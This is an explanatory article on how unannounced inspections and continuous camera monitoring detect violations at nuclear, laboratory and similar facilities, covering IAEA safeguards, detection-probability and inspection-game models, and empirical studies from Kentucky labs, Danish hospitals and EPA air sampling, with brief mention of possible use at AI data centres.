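# Unannounced inspections and continuous video monitoring: what each can verify in sensitive facilities

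## What are the two methods, and what are they asked to verify?

Unannounced inspections and continuous video monitoring are two ways for an outside authority to check that a sensitive facility follows its rules. In an unannounced inspection, the facility learns of the visit only when the inspectors arrive. In continuous video monitoring, fixed cameras record around the clock, whether someone watches the footage live, reviews it later or only samples it. Most experience with these methods comes from nuclear sites, laboratories and farms that guard against animal disease. Their use in data centres that train AI models is still largely a proposal.

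Suppose a storeroom has one door and holds forty steel canisters of dangerous material. For now, it matters little whether the material is plutonium oxide or freeze-dried bacteria. Two workers hold the keys, and the rules require both to be present whenever the door is open, to wear gloves, and to record in a logbook every canister they move. A camera on the opposite wall faces the door. In a US laboratory that holds listed pathogens or toxins, the door would count as a "security barrier" under the federal regulations, which are published online in the eCFR. One named employee, the "Responsible Official", would have the authority to make sure that the laboratory complies. The workers and this official all belong to the facility, whereas the verifier comes from outside and starts with little more than the facility's assurances and its logbook.

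If the canisters held nuclear material, the verifier in most countries would be the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its checks are called safeguards, and it uses them to establish that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The US government uses the word more loosely, as the Acronym Institute pointed out, to include domestic work such as physical protection and the accounting of material.

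### Visits

Visits differ first in how much warning the facility gets. Before an announced inspection, it knows the date well in advance. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary (2022) gives the notice period for routine inspections under the agency's standard agreement as at least 24 hours for facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and one week for all others. Even 24 hours is enough time for a facility to tidy its storeroom and fill gaps in its logbook.

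In an unannounced inspection, the IAEA gives the state no notice before inspectors arrive. The standard agreement permits this for only a portion of routine inspections, as "a supplementary measure". American rules for pathogen laboratories go further. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections*, a laboratory must admit inspectors to any site where it does regulated work, and let them copy the records, "without prior notification". The CDC, the US public health agency that helps run the programme, describes this as authority to enter any registered entity at any time and without preconditions.

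The amount of notice a facility gets is separate from how predictable the inspection date is, though the two are easily confused. A facility can prepare for unannounced inspections if they always fall on the first Monday of the month, and it can prepare for a randomly chosen date if the inspector gives a week's notice. A short-notice random inspection combines a randomly chosen time with a warning of hours or a few days. Official names do not always reflect how much notice is given. The IAEA's "limited frequency unannounced access", which it uses at certain uranium enrichment plants, gives inspectors entry to the centrifuge halls at short notice.

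A verifier can also station people on the site. The IAEA uses the term "continuous inspection" when its staff follow the flow of material by witnessing key operations and recording operating data, which does not always require someone to be there all the time. A resident inspector gives up surprise, since the workers know where she is, but she leaves them few gaps to exploit. Resident inspection also takes a lot of staff time. The IAEA counts inspection effort in person-days. A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours in one day, and even a twenty-minute visit counts as a full one. Keeping one inspector at the storeroom door day and night would take three person-days every day, or 1,095 a year, which is more than three and a half person-years at the IAEA's rate of 300 person-days to a person-year.

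AI developers are now discussing a similar arrangement, the embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator who works inside the company with standing access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this access as comparable to an employee's, so evaluators could observe training and speak with staff. Audit access is the wider term for the places, people, records and systems that an outside auditor of an AI developer may examine. It can extend beyond the models, since some evaluators also assess a company's safety protocols, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). It might one day include the AI compute facility, a data centre whose specialised chips train or run large models. The terms are still largely unsettled. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent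 reviews* reports that one measure under discussion is for company employees to observe the evaluators as they work.

### Cameras and their footage

"Continuous" monitoring means that a camera covers all hours, not necessarily that it records moving footage. Fournier (2016) explains in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* that the IAEA's cameras take still pictures at set intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more, because stills use less battery power and are easier to process. At ten-minute intervals, a camera takes 144 pictures a day, and a worker who needs four minutes to carry out a canister can do so between two of them. The long interval would do no harm if the canisters were so heavy that moving one took a crane, which is why the agency uses longer intervals in storage areas than in enrichment plants.

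Who owns the camera matters more than its optics. If the facility owns the camera and keeps the recordings, the verifier receives only what the facility hands over, and a lost file or a moved camera could be the result of an accident or of tampering. A verifier that owns the camera, and alone can decrypt its pictures, avoids much of this problem. In a middle option, which the IAEA calls joint use equipment, the agency shares a device with the state or the operator under written procedures meant to keep its conclusions independent. The IAEA needs consent even to use its own devices. For example, under the European safeguards agreement described in *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), it may put its seals on a container only where the parties have agreed to this and specified it in the detailed arrangements.

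The footage may then stay in a recorder on the site until an inspector collects it, or it may go straight to the verifier's office by remote data transmission. The choice matters most when something goes wrong. If a camera that transmits nothing fails the day after a visit, the verifier learns of the gap only at the next visit. With remote transmission, the verifier can also receive regular data on the condition of the equipment, early enough to repair it or ask questions.

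Video monitoring detects nothing unless someone watches the footage. A guard who watches live can raise the alarm while a canister is still in the corridor, whereas a reviewer who watches six weeks later can establish what happened and when, but only after the canister has gone. At the IAEA, software picks out the frames with movement, and inspectors compare these with the operations that the facility has reported. Unreviewed footage may still deter workers from misconduct, as long as they do not know that nobody reviews it.

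A camera records movement but cannot measure radiation, as Fournier notes, so a full canister and an empty one look the same on screen. The IAEA therefore pairs many of its cameras with radiation detectors.

### Seals, tamper indication and continuity of knowledge

The storeroom camera faces the door, so inspectors rely on seals to detect whether workers inside have opened a canister. A seal joins the movable parts of a container, such as a lid and its rim, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. A seal can't stop someone with cutters, but it leaves evidence of the opening. The IAEA's metal seals have unique markings on their inner surfaces, which staff record before use and compare when a seal returns to headquarters, according to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*. Electronic seals send pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre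 and log the time of every opening. Inspectors also have to examine the container and the fastening, because an intact seal proves very little if the canister has a hole in its base.

Seals, housings and digital signatures are all forms of tamper indication, which means they show whether anyone has interfered with equipment or records. A camera housing can show that someone has opened it. A digital signature can show that a picture came from a particular camera and that nobody has altered it since. In *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*, Smartt and Gastelum distinguish devices that guard a recognised opening, such as a hasp, from enclosures that reveal a breach anywhere in a panel or a whole volume. Enclosures matter because an intruder may go through a panel instead of the hasp. Smartt and Gastelum consider them as significant as the devices, but note that researchers have worked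 on them less.

All this equipment helps maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that material or equipment verified earlier has not been moved or altered since. Suppose an inspector measures the contents of all forty canisters in January, seals them and leaves the camera running. If the seals are intact in June and the footage is complete, she can rely on her January results instead of measuring everything again. If the camera recorded nothing for a night in March and two seals look doubtful, she has to measure canisters again. Confidence in the record can also fall between these two cases. According to *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, it depends on factors such as the time since the last measurement, the authentication of the data and any known past failures in the system.

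Continuity of knowledge preserves an earlier finding but cannot replace one. If canister 17 already held sand in January and nobody measured it, six months of flawless records show only that its contents have not changed. A break in the record does not prove theft, but the IAEA treats an anomaly in its seals or cameras as a reason to verify the material itself, which usually means sending people to measure it.

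### Three things to find out

A verifier may want to know whether staff in the storeroom follow daily rules, such as wearing gloves, having two people present, and recording every movement. Compliance with these rules can change within minutes. Klane, in *Lab Inspections Involve More than You Think*, quotes Stephen Larson, a safety director at Tufts University, who uses announced visits to look at equipment and discuss training, and unannounced visits to see how laboratory staff behave and whether they wear protective gear. He suggests four unannounced visits and one announced visit a year.

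This advice reflects the observer effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching. Staff have days to adjust before an announced visit, but only the minutes it takes for word to get from the front desk to the storeroom before an unannounced one. A camera influences them all the time, or until they stop thinking about it. The effect distorts the results for a verifier who wants to learn what ordinary practice looks like, but it is the goal for one who only wants workers to wear gloves.

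Checking whether the declared material is still in place is a different task that has little to do with behaviour. A canister removed on Tuesday is still missing on Friday, so even an announced visit can reveal the loss, unless someone has filled the space in the meantime. Seals and cameras work well for this because they cover the weeks between visits.

The hardest thing to verify is that nothing undeclared is going on. The IAEA distinguishes undeclared production at a facility it knows about from undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country. In its example of the first, an operator puts extra uranium into a reactor under safeguards, leaves it there until some has turned into plutonium, and then removes it. A well-placed camera might record this, but it could not detect work at another site. An inspector can open a cupboard, take a swipe from a bench or question staff, but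 only where she is allowed to go. In routine inspections under the standard agreement, she has access only to agreed "strategic points" and the facility's records.

### Lapses, concealment and deterrence

A careless worker, such as one who forgets his gloves, neither times the lapse nor hides it, so an inspector who happens to be in the room will notice it, and a camera will record it if it covers the right spot. A strategic violator chooses the time and place of a violation to avoid the known checks. The concealment methods in the IAEA's catalogue apply easily to the storeroom. The facility could borrow a canister from a sister site for the duration of an inspection. It could put a dummy on the shelf, which a measurement would detect but a count or a camera would not. It could also falsify the logbook, tamper with the camera or keep the inspector waiting at the gate.

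Each method has a weakness against such a person. A camera records continuously, but its view is fixed, and anyone who works in the room can learn what lies outside the frame. He cannot plan around an unannounced visit in the same way, but he can gamble that no inspector will come, because on most days none does.

Detection probability and timeliness measure how well a check detects violations. Detection probability is the chance that a method reveals a particular violation. For an inspector who samples canisters, it combines the chance that she picks a false one with the chance that her instrument shows it to be false. Timeliness is how soon after a violation begins the method detects it. The IAEA estimates that plutonium metal could be made into finished weapon components within seven to ten days, and low-enriched uranium within three to twelve months. A monthly visit that was certain to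 find a missing canister would therefore come soon enough for the uranium but could come weeks too late for the plutonium.

A method can be good at detecting violations but poor at deterring them, or the reverse. A dummy camera with a red light can deter people even though it records nothing. A hidden camera can detect violations, but it deters nobody until someone hears of it. Unannounced inspections can deter violations even on days when no inspector is nearby, provided that workers believe one might come and expect to be punished for what she finds. The IAEA expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect, but it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Deterrence is hard to measure because a year of inspections with no findings could mean that the facility never intended to cheat, decided against it, or hid the evidence well.

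## How likely is each method to catch a violation?

An inspector who visits a storeroom on a random day can look at everything in it for an hour or two, but sees nothing between visits. A camera that covers only the door records all year but misses what happens in the rest of the room. A small model shows how much this difference matters. Its inputs are invented, so the results are illustrative and not an estimate for any real facility.

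### A model of one violation

Suppose that visits come at random, at an average rate of r a year, with no pattern that anyone could learn. A violation lasts for a time d, and an inspector who is present while it is going on recognises it with probability q. On average, r × q × d visits will then coincide with the violation and expose it. The chance that no visit does so is exp(−r·q·d), which gives the detection probability:

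P(visits) = 1 − exp(−r·q·d)

With 12 visits a year and an inspector who never misses anything (q = 1), visits catch a 3-day violation about 9% of the time and a 60-day violation about 86% of the time. The verifier would need about 84 visits a year to catch the 3-day violation half the time, and about 280 to catch it 90% of the time.

Real inspectorates visit much less often. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able to Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) reports that the IAEA carried out 1,750 inspections in 2010 and had 1,125 facilities under safeguards in 2012. That is roughly 1.6 inspections per facility per year. Random visits at that rate would catch the 3-day violation just over 1% of the time and the 60-day violation about 23% of the time. The agency visits some types of plant far more often than others, so the average understates its chances of catching a violation at the most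 sensitive ones.

The chance that a camera catches a single act, such as carrying a canister out of the storeroom, is coverage × uptime × recognition. Coverage is the share of the act's possible locations that the camera can see, uptime is the share of the time that the camera works, and recognition is the chance that a reviewer understands what the footage shows. With coverage of 0.6, uptime of 0.98 and recognition of 0.5, the camera catches the act about 29% of the time. Perfect uptime would add less than one percentage point, but raising recognition to 0.9 through better review would bring the total to 53%.

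A camera is no more likely to catch a longer violation unless someone passes the lens again. Five trips along the same route, each with a separate chance of recognition, would raise the chance of detection to about 58%. More trips could not raise it above 60%, because in the other 40% of cases the whole route is outside the frame.

A violation escapes only when both methods miss it. If the methods are independent, the chance of this is the product of their miss probabilities. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) use the same rule in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, to combine the checking of seals with an inspector's other work. For the 3-day violation, the chance of a miss is 0.91 × 0.71, or 0.64, so visits and camera together catch it about 36% of the time. They catch the 60-day violation about 90% of the time, even if only one act in those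 60 days takes place in front of the camera.

The probability of catching a violation is harder to estimate for video monitoring than for unannounced inspections. According to *Containment and Surveillance*, nobody can calculate a detection probability for a facility where inspectors make only qualitative measurements or none.

### Evidence that outlasts the act

The estimate so far assumes that the inspector must be in the building during the violation to catch it. Many violations leave evidence, such as a broken seal, an empty place on the shelf or a logbook that no longer matches the stock. If evidence of the 3-day act remains for 180 days, the inspector has 183 days to find it, and the same 12 visits a year catch it over 99% of the time instead of 9%.

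For this reason, sampling, inventories and records matter more than being present at the right moment. An inspector who watches people work learns only about the time she is there, but comparing a canister count with the books can reveal violations from any day since the last count, unless someone has altered the evidence to hide them.

The 99% figure still depends on her never overlooking a trace. Suppose that one of the forty canisters is a dummy and that she has time to measure ten, chosen at random, on each visit. She then has a 25% chance of finding the dummy on any one visit and about a 78% chance over the 183 days. Larger violations are easier to find. If four of the canisters were dummies, she would have a 70% chance of finding at least one in a single visit. The same arithmetic would apply to a verifier who sampled AI chips in a data centre.

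Avenhaus and Krieger work with similar constraints in German stores for spent nuclear fuel, where the fuel is kept in heavy, sealed casks and a violation would leave a broken seal. An inspector needs about five minutes to check a seal and may have only two or three hours inside the store during a one-day visit, which is enough for 24 to 36 seals. The store at Lingen has room for 125 loaded casks. If one seal in a full store is broken, the inspector has a 19% to 29% chance of checking it.

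The inspector also has to reach the right store. Germany had 16 of these stores, and under the European arrangements each was to have at least a 20% chance of an unannounced visit in any year. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that four visits a year in total are enough, giving each store a chance of about 21%. They also note that the 20% figure has no stated justification in the arrangements. Multiplying the chance of a visit by the chance that the inspector then finds a single broken seal means that an unannounced visit would find one in a given store in roughly one year out of twenty. The visits only supplement regular inspections and a yearly inventory.

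Traces make detection more likely, but it can still be slow. With 12 random visits a year and a perfect inspector, the chance of finding the evidence is 28% within ten days of the start of the violation and 95% within 90 days. Detection within 90 days would be soon enough for low-enriched uranium, but not for plutonium metal, which has a conversion time of seven to ten days.

### A violator who plans ahead

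In the model, violations happen at random times and places. This assumption is reasonable for accidental violations, such as a worker forgetting his gloves, but someone trying to avoid detection chooses the time and place.

If the 12 visits fall on fixed monthly dates, they catch a careless 3-day lapse about 10% of the time, slightly more often than random visits do. But they never catch a 3-day violation that begins just after a visit, unless it leaves a trace. A violator who plans ahead can also evade a camera. Its coverage of 0.6 was an average over the places a careless worker might use. If someone knows where the frame ends and can move the act out of view, coverage for that act falls towards zero, and so does the camera's 29% chance of catching it.

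The hours of inspections also have to be random. Avenhaus and Krieger point out in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) that a facility might not grant access at a random moment such as 2:17 on a Sunday morning. If inspectors come only during working hours, they will miss a violation that begins and ends within a weekend, even if their dates are random.

Another weakness of visits is that the facility can see them happen, so a strategic violator can wait until the inspector has left before deciding what to do. Avenhaus and Krieger calculated in 2010 how much longer this lets a violation go undetected, for a store with a yearly inventory and inspectors who miss nothing. With one visit a year, a violator who must fix his plan in January can expect to go undetected for about 4.4 months, while one who can wait to see when the visit happens can expect six. With two visits, the figures are about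 2.6 months and four. Remote surveillance reveals less, since workers can see the camera but not which hours of footage a reviewer picks. The monograph treats it as a form of inspection that the operator cannot observe.

The 2010 study also has a result that surprised its authors. If violations leave lasting traces and the violator can watch the visits, the inspectorate loses nothing by announcing the date. Suppose it makes its one visit in the middle of the year. If a facility breaks a seal in January, the inspector finds it six months later. If the facility waits until she has left, the year-end inventory reveals the violation, also after six months. Knowing the date therefore doesn't let the facility delay detection beyond six months. If the inspector has only a one-in-four chance of noticing the broken seal, the average time to detection rises to nearly ten months, even with the best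 choice of date.

The result depends on evidence that nobody can remove, so it does not apply to gloves, or to a missing canister that the facility can replace with a borrowed one for the day of the visit.

### Inspection games

When the violator and the inspector each react to the other, the right tool is game theory. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may gain by breaking a rule and plans the violation with her checks in mind. According to the monograph by Avenhaus and Krieger, the first published example was probably *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher 1962), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. Dresher's inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests, and must decide how to spread these examinations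 over a longer series.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended Dresher's game and gave explicit formulas for its solution. The smallest version has two periods and one visit. The facility wants to commit one violation, and it will notice if the inspector comes in the first period. A successful violation gives the facility 1 point and costs the inspector 1 point. If she catches it, the points go the other way. Legal behaviour throughout counts as zero. The table gives the inspector's points for each combination of choices in the first period.

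| | Facility obeys the rules in period 1 | Facility violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector saves the visit for period 2 | 0 | −1 |

The top left entry is −1 because the inspector has already used her visit, so the facility can commit a violation in the second period without being caught. The bottom left entry is 0 because the facility knows she will come in the second period, so it complies.

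The inspector has to choose at random when to visit, because the facility can exploit any fixed choice. If it knows that she always visits in period 1, it waits, and if it knows that she always saves the visit for later, it violates at once. Let p be her probability of visiting in period 1. Her expected score is −p if the facility obeys in that period and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if it violates. The two are equal when p = 1/3, and her score is then −1/3 whatever the facility does. The same calculation for the facility gives a probability of 1/3 of violating in period 1. These probabilities are the two sides' mixed strategies, and neither side can improve its result by changing its own odds alone.

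The inspector visits early only a third of the time, rather than half, because a visit restrains the facility only until she makes it. With 12 periods, four visits and the same points, von Stengel's formula gives a 29% chance of a visit in the first period, slightly less than the one in three that an even spread would give. The best chance of visiting in a given period depends on how many periods and visits remain, not on how many violations have already succeeded. The inspector can therefore calculate it even though she can't know what happened while she was away.

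The inspector can do better still by committing to a strategy and announcing its probabilities, but never the date of a visit. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. In von Stengel's analysis, the facility then acts legally for as long as any visit remains. Without the announcement, the facility in the two-period game violates in five cases out of nine and goes undetected in four. With the announcement, it violates in three cases out of nine, always after the inspector has used up her visit, so she catches none of these violations.

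Any inspectorate with a fixed yearly quota has a practical problem, because a facility is free from inspection after the last visit of the year. If a storeroom is due 12 visits and the twelfth takes place in October, everyone there knows that no inspector will come in November or December. In *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2018) compare a fixed number of visits, known to the operator, with a scheme that fixes only the expected number. They find that the fixed number has no deterrent effect, and note that the alternative may cost more. An inspectorate that uses the alternative has to keep staff in reserve for years when chance produces more visits than average.

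The games also give a condition for deterrence. A facility gains G from an undetected violation, loses L from a detected one, and gets nothing from obeying. If the detection probability is P, obeying is the better choice when L/G is greater than (1 − P)/P. To deter the 3-day violation, the loss would have to be nearly ten times the gain with visits alone, but only about 1.8 times the gain with the camera as well. In their 2010 study, Avenhaus and Krieger concede that nobody has estimated these gains and losses for a state that breaks its nuclear commitments, so they measure success by detection time instead.

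Planners have nevertheless begun to use such models. *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* argues that an inspectorate should consider the deterrent effect of unpredictable visits when deciding how many short-notice random inspections to make at plants that handle low-enriched uranium. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, combine an inspection game with a simulation of violations at a uranium enrichment plant to find the most efficient set of safeguards an inspectorate can afford.

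### False alarms

A reviewer or an inspector can also see a violation where there is none. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's book on the mathematics of verification, notes that in practice the inspected party behaves legally in the vast majority of cases, and that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms. Because so many events are innocent, even a small error rate can produce many false alarms.

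Suppose the software picks out 10,000 sequences of movement at the storeroom door in a year, and ten of them show a real violation. The reviewer recognises five of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100 innocent events, so fewer than one in twenty of her flags is a real violation. If every flag led to a surprise visit, the inspectors would make about 100 pointless trips a year and would probably soon start to respond more slowly.

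The reviewer could flag only the clearest cases. If this reduced her flags to 0.1% of innocent events and 20% of violations, she would flag about ten innocent events and two real violations. One flag in six would be genuine, but she would miss eight violations out of ten. In general, the chance of missing a violation approaches 100% as the chance of a false alarm approaches zero, according to the Avenhaus and Krieger monograph.

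*Containment and Surveillance* reports that recording only when the scene changes can reduce the footage for review by a factor of up to 20. But this removes only pictures in which nothing moves, so the reviewer still has to check all the legitimate movements that cause false alarms.

Following up each flag with a different kind of check is more useful. Suppose an inspector goes to the storeroom after each of the 105 flags and measures the canisters. If she confirms 90% of the real violations and wrongly reports a violation in 2% of the false alarms, she ends up with four or five real violations and two false ones. About 70% of her findings are genuine, compared with 5% of the reviewer's flags. Video monitoring can therefore help direct inspections even when it is too unreliable to prove a violation.

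### When both methods fail together

The combined figures of 36% and 90% hold only if the two methods fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. This is plausible when a camera breaks down by chance, but much less so when the facility supplies the camera's electricity, opens the gate to the inspector and provides the escort who chooses her route. The same manager can then cut the camera's power on the night of the violation and delay the inspector with a long safety briefing on the morning of a visit.

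Suppose that the facility defeats both methods in one case out of five, and that they work independently the rest of the time. The chance of catching the 60-day violation then falls from 90% to 72%. Better cameras and more frequent visits cannot raise it above 80%, because the facility would still defeat both methods in one case out of five. The verifier would gain more from a battery that the facility cannot reach, or from a right to walk through the building without waiting for an escort.

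Linking the two methods can also help the verifier. If she sends an inspector whenever the video cuts out, a violator who switches off the camera to avoid being recorded makes an inspection more likely.

Both methods also miss violations at sites they don't cover. Roberts examined the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity and found that the IAEA had apparently met its formal goals for timely detection while the activity was under way. Of the four violations, the agency itself detected only North Korea's. Until Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered, the agency had understood its task as checking the sites that states declared. An undeclared site has no camera coverage and no visits, so the model gives a zero chance of detecting work there.

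## What do surprise visits find that scheduled visits miss?

The detection model counted visits without considering whether staff knew about them beforehand. Advance notice made a large difference in laboratories at the University of Kentucky. Trucks (2017), in *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Unannounced Safety Inspections Versus Announced Inspections*, analysed 2,098 inspections that biosafety staff carried out there from January 2012 to December 2016. In 2012, 75% of the laboratories had no faults at their announced inspections, but only 16% of the same laboratories had none at unannounced inspections that year.

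### The Kentucky laboratories

Announced and unannounced inspections at Kentucky differed in scope as well as warning. In the annual announced inspection, the inspector worked through a full checklist of rooms, equipment and procedures, and interviewed staff to see whether they understood the rules. In an unannounced inspection, the inspector walked quickly through the laboratory with a short list of things anyone can see without asking questions. Inspectors on these visits spoke to staff only when something needed fixing at once, and otherwise emailed them afterwards. To make the results comparable, Trucks used only the 21 categories of fault that appeared on both lists, and only laboratories that had both kinds of visit in a given year.

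| Year | No faults at announced visits | No faults at unannounced visits | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 75% | 16% | 59 |
| 2013 | 76% | 47% | 29 |
| 2014 | 85% | 47% | 38 |
| 2015 | 82% | 63% | 19 |
| 2016 | 92% | 74% | 18 |

The number of faults fell in a similar way. On the study's trend lines, inspectors found about 1.6 faults per unannounced visit in 2012 and 0.3 in 2016, compared with about 0.5 and 0.1 per announced visit.

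Many of these faults were easy to fix, and staff who knew an inspector was coming could do so beforehand. In 2012, inspectors found soap or paper towels missing at the sink on about 17 of every 100 unannounced visits but only about six of every 100 announced ones, again going by the trend lines. By 2016, the figure was about one in 100 for both.

Other faults are almost impossible to find at an announced visit. In five years, no announced inspection found a laboratory unlocked and unattended, because staff who expect an inspector are there to meet her. Trucks draws the same conclusion about people wearing protective gear in the hallway. An open, unattended storeroom of dangerous material would be among the worst possible faults, and an announced inspection would be very unlikely to find it.

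Trucks also argues that the unannounced visits made the laboratories safer, but the evidence for this is weaker. Every laboratory in the comparison had both kinds of visit, so there was no group with only announced visits for comparison. Unannounced visits had not been routine before 2012, so the laboratories also got more visits overall, and Trucks acknowledges that the extra visits alone might explain the improvement. The study also suggests that laboratories could reach the 2012 results of announced inspections within four years without any announced inspections, but announced inspections continued throughout the five years.

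Staff may also have learned what was on the short list. Faults that someone can fix once, such as a missing hazard label, became rarer, but re-use of disposable gloves, which is a habit, rose and fell over the years with no overall decline. Gloves are only one category out of 21, but a quick visual check may well improve the condition of a room more than it changes how people work there.

The inspectors may account for part of the gap between the two kinds of visit. At announced visits they had to do interviews and complete a long checklist, so they could have paid less attention to soap and door signs. They also knew which kind of visit they were making, and Trucks was the university's assistant biological safety officer. These problems could explain some of the 59 points in 2012, but probably not most, and they do not explain the unlocked rooms.

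The study gives its threshold for significance as P < 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05. This doesn't affect the finding, because the difference between the two kinds of visit has a P value below 0.0001 in every year. The study also reports that compliance at unannounced visits increased by 462.5%, but the increase from 16% to 74% is 362.5%. The reported figure is 74% expressed as a percentage of 16%.

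The results come from a single institution, and nobody filmed the laboratories, so the data cannot show what happened when no inspector was there. The evidence for a comparison with cameras comes from farms in Québec.

### A randomised trial that found no difference

A trial in Danish hospitals tested the effect of advance notice more strictly. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 23 public hospitals to announced or unannounced accreditation visits, in which outside experts check a hospital against national standards. Every hospital received a date for a meeting about the results and expected the experts to come in the two days before it. The experts came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

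The experts used 113 indicators and produced 16,202 usable measurements. They judged the standards to be consistently met in 96.0% of measurements at unannounced visits and 96.5% at announced ones. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points worse at unannounced visits to 1.3 points better. The researchers had expected to find faults in 5% of measurements with notice and 10% without, but the result rules out a gap that large.

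One likely reason that notice mattered so much in Kentucky and so little in Denmark is that Danish managers who knew the inspection date had no formal incentive to prepare. The researchers had agreed that the results would not be made public or affect accreditation. If those managers did not prepare, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. Ehlers and colleagues raise this possibility but could not confirm it. At Kentucky, the results of announced inspections went into the laboratory's registration with the university's biosafety committee.

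The kind of fault probably mattered too. Many of the Danish indicators concerned how a hospital organises its work, which is hard to change in a few weeks, whereas a worker could fix much of the Kentucky list in minutes. The Danish hospitals were also performing so well that inspectors had little left to find. The two studies suggest that surprise is most useful when a facility has a reason to prepare and can hide the fault quickly, as would be the case for a strategic violator who can borrow a canister for the day.

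In a smaller study of Dutch nursing homes, *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), inspectors visited homes first without warning and later by appointment. The unannounced visits gave inspectors a better view of the care that residents received, but did not reveal more risks or different ones.

### How long does surprise last?

Staff at a hospital or a laboratory soon hear that an inspector is in the building. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, inspects them without notice. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared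 with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points. The gap was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%, and it disappeared once the inspectors had left.

An effect of this size could easily be due to chance, so the researchers randomly reshuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real drop in mortality was larger than 99.5% of the drops they got with the reshuffled dates. They found no significant change in more specific measures, such as *Clostridium difficile* infections. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers thought staff were probably more vigilant in general, since the effect did not seem to come from the particular things inspectors check.

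Staff may work more carefully once they know an inspector is present. This is good for patients, but it means that by the second day of an unannounced visit, the inspector may no longer be seeing normal practice. The first hour is therefore more useful to her than the rest of the visit, and she should use it to check whatever staff can change fastest. At the storeroom, she would go straight to the door and the logbook and leave the safety briefing for later.

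### Predictable dates

An inspectorate can also lose the advantage of surprise by keeping to a timetable. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on more than 1,200 sites to measure particles in the air. Many sample only every sixth day, because daily sampling costs about twice as much (roughly $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000, by the agency's 1993 estimate). The EPA publishes each year's sampling dates in advance.

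*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses 13 years of satellite data, an independent record that the Kentucky study lacked, to compare sampling days with the five days between them. Near the 1,193 sites that sampled every sixth day, the satellite recorded 1.6% less particle pollution on sampling days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. Hardly anything else that affects the air follows a six-day cycle, so other causes are unlikely to explain the difference.

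Two checks support the view that the schedule caused the gap. Zou found no such pattern around sites that sampled every day. And at 490 sites that the authorities closed during the period, the gap disappeared after the closure because the air became dirtier on the former sampling days, while the other days changed little. Polluters had therefore been reducing their emissions on sampling days, rather than simply moving them to the days in between.

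They also seem to have done so mainly when the county risked exceeding the pollution limit. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's average pollution in the previous month had been above the yearly limit, and there was no gap when pollution was well below it. Counties with many wood-product factories were more likely to have large gaps. Zou suggests this is because such factories run at only about 60% of capacity and can shift their production by a day or two. A coal-fired power plant that runs around the clock cannot easily do this. Moving a canister takes far less effort than slowing down a sawmill, so a predictable inspection date could be even easier to exploit at a storeroom.

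Local governments may also have contributed. When they expect bad air, they can issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, with some freedom over the timing. Zou found that a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a sampling day. This affected only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, but it shows that officials can time their actions to the schedule. Counties have a motive to do so, since they may lose federal road money if they exceed the limit.

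The 1.6% figure may understate how serious the behaviour was. The satellite measures all the particles above a ten-by-ten-kilometre square, whatever their source, so the few polluters who responded may have cut their emissions by much more.

Sampling more often would help. Around sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and too small to distinguish from zero. Zou also considers random dates, but sees practical difficulties. Local staff have to know the dates because the filters need a lot of manual work, and if the EPA drew up a random list at the start of the year, officials might pass it on to the polluters. Nuclear or laboratory inspectors could face the same problem whenever they have to tell a local office that they are coming.

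### What workers say would make them comply

Random timing makes it harder to plan around a visit, but it may do little to make ordinary workers more careful. In *Best practices for implementing biosafety inspections in a clinical laboratory*, Qin, Tseng and colleagues (2023) surveyed 188 workers from 35 clinical laboratories in Chengdu, China. Each worker saw eight pairs of hypothetical inspection schemes and chose the one in each pair that would make them more willing to follow the safety rules. The schemes differed in who inspected, how often, whether the timing was fixed or random, how workers learned the result, and what happened afterwards.

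From these choices, the researchers estimated how likely workers would be to comply under each possible scheme. Their model gives a compliance rate of 26% for the baseline, a weekly inspection by the laboratory director at a fixed time, with no feedback and no consequences. Retraining workers after a poor result raises the rate to 51%, and recognition for a good result raises it to about 50%. Random timing alone raises it only to about 29%.

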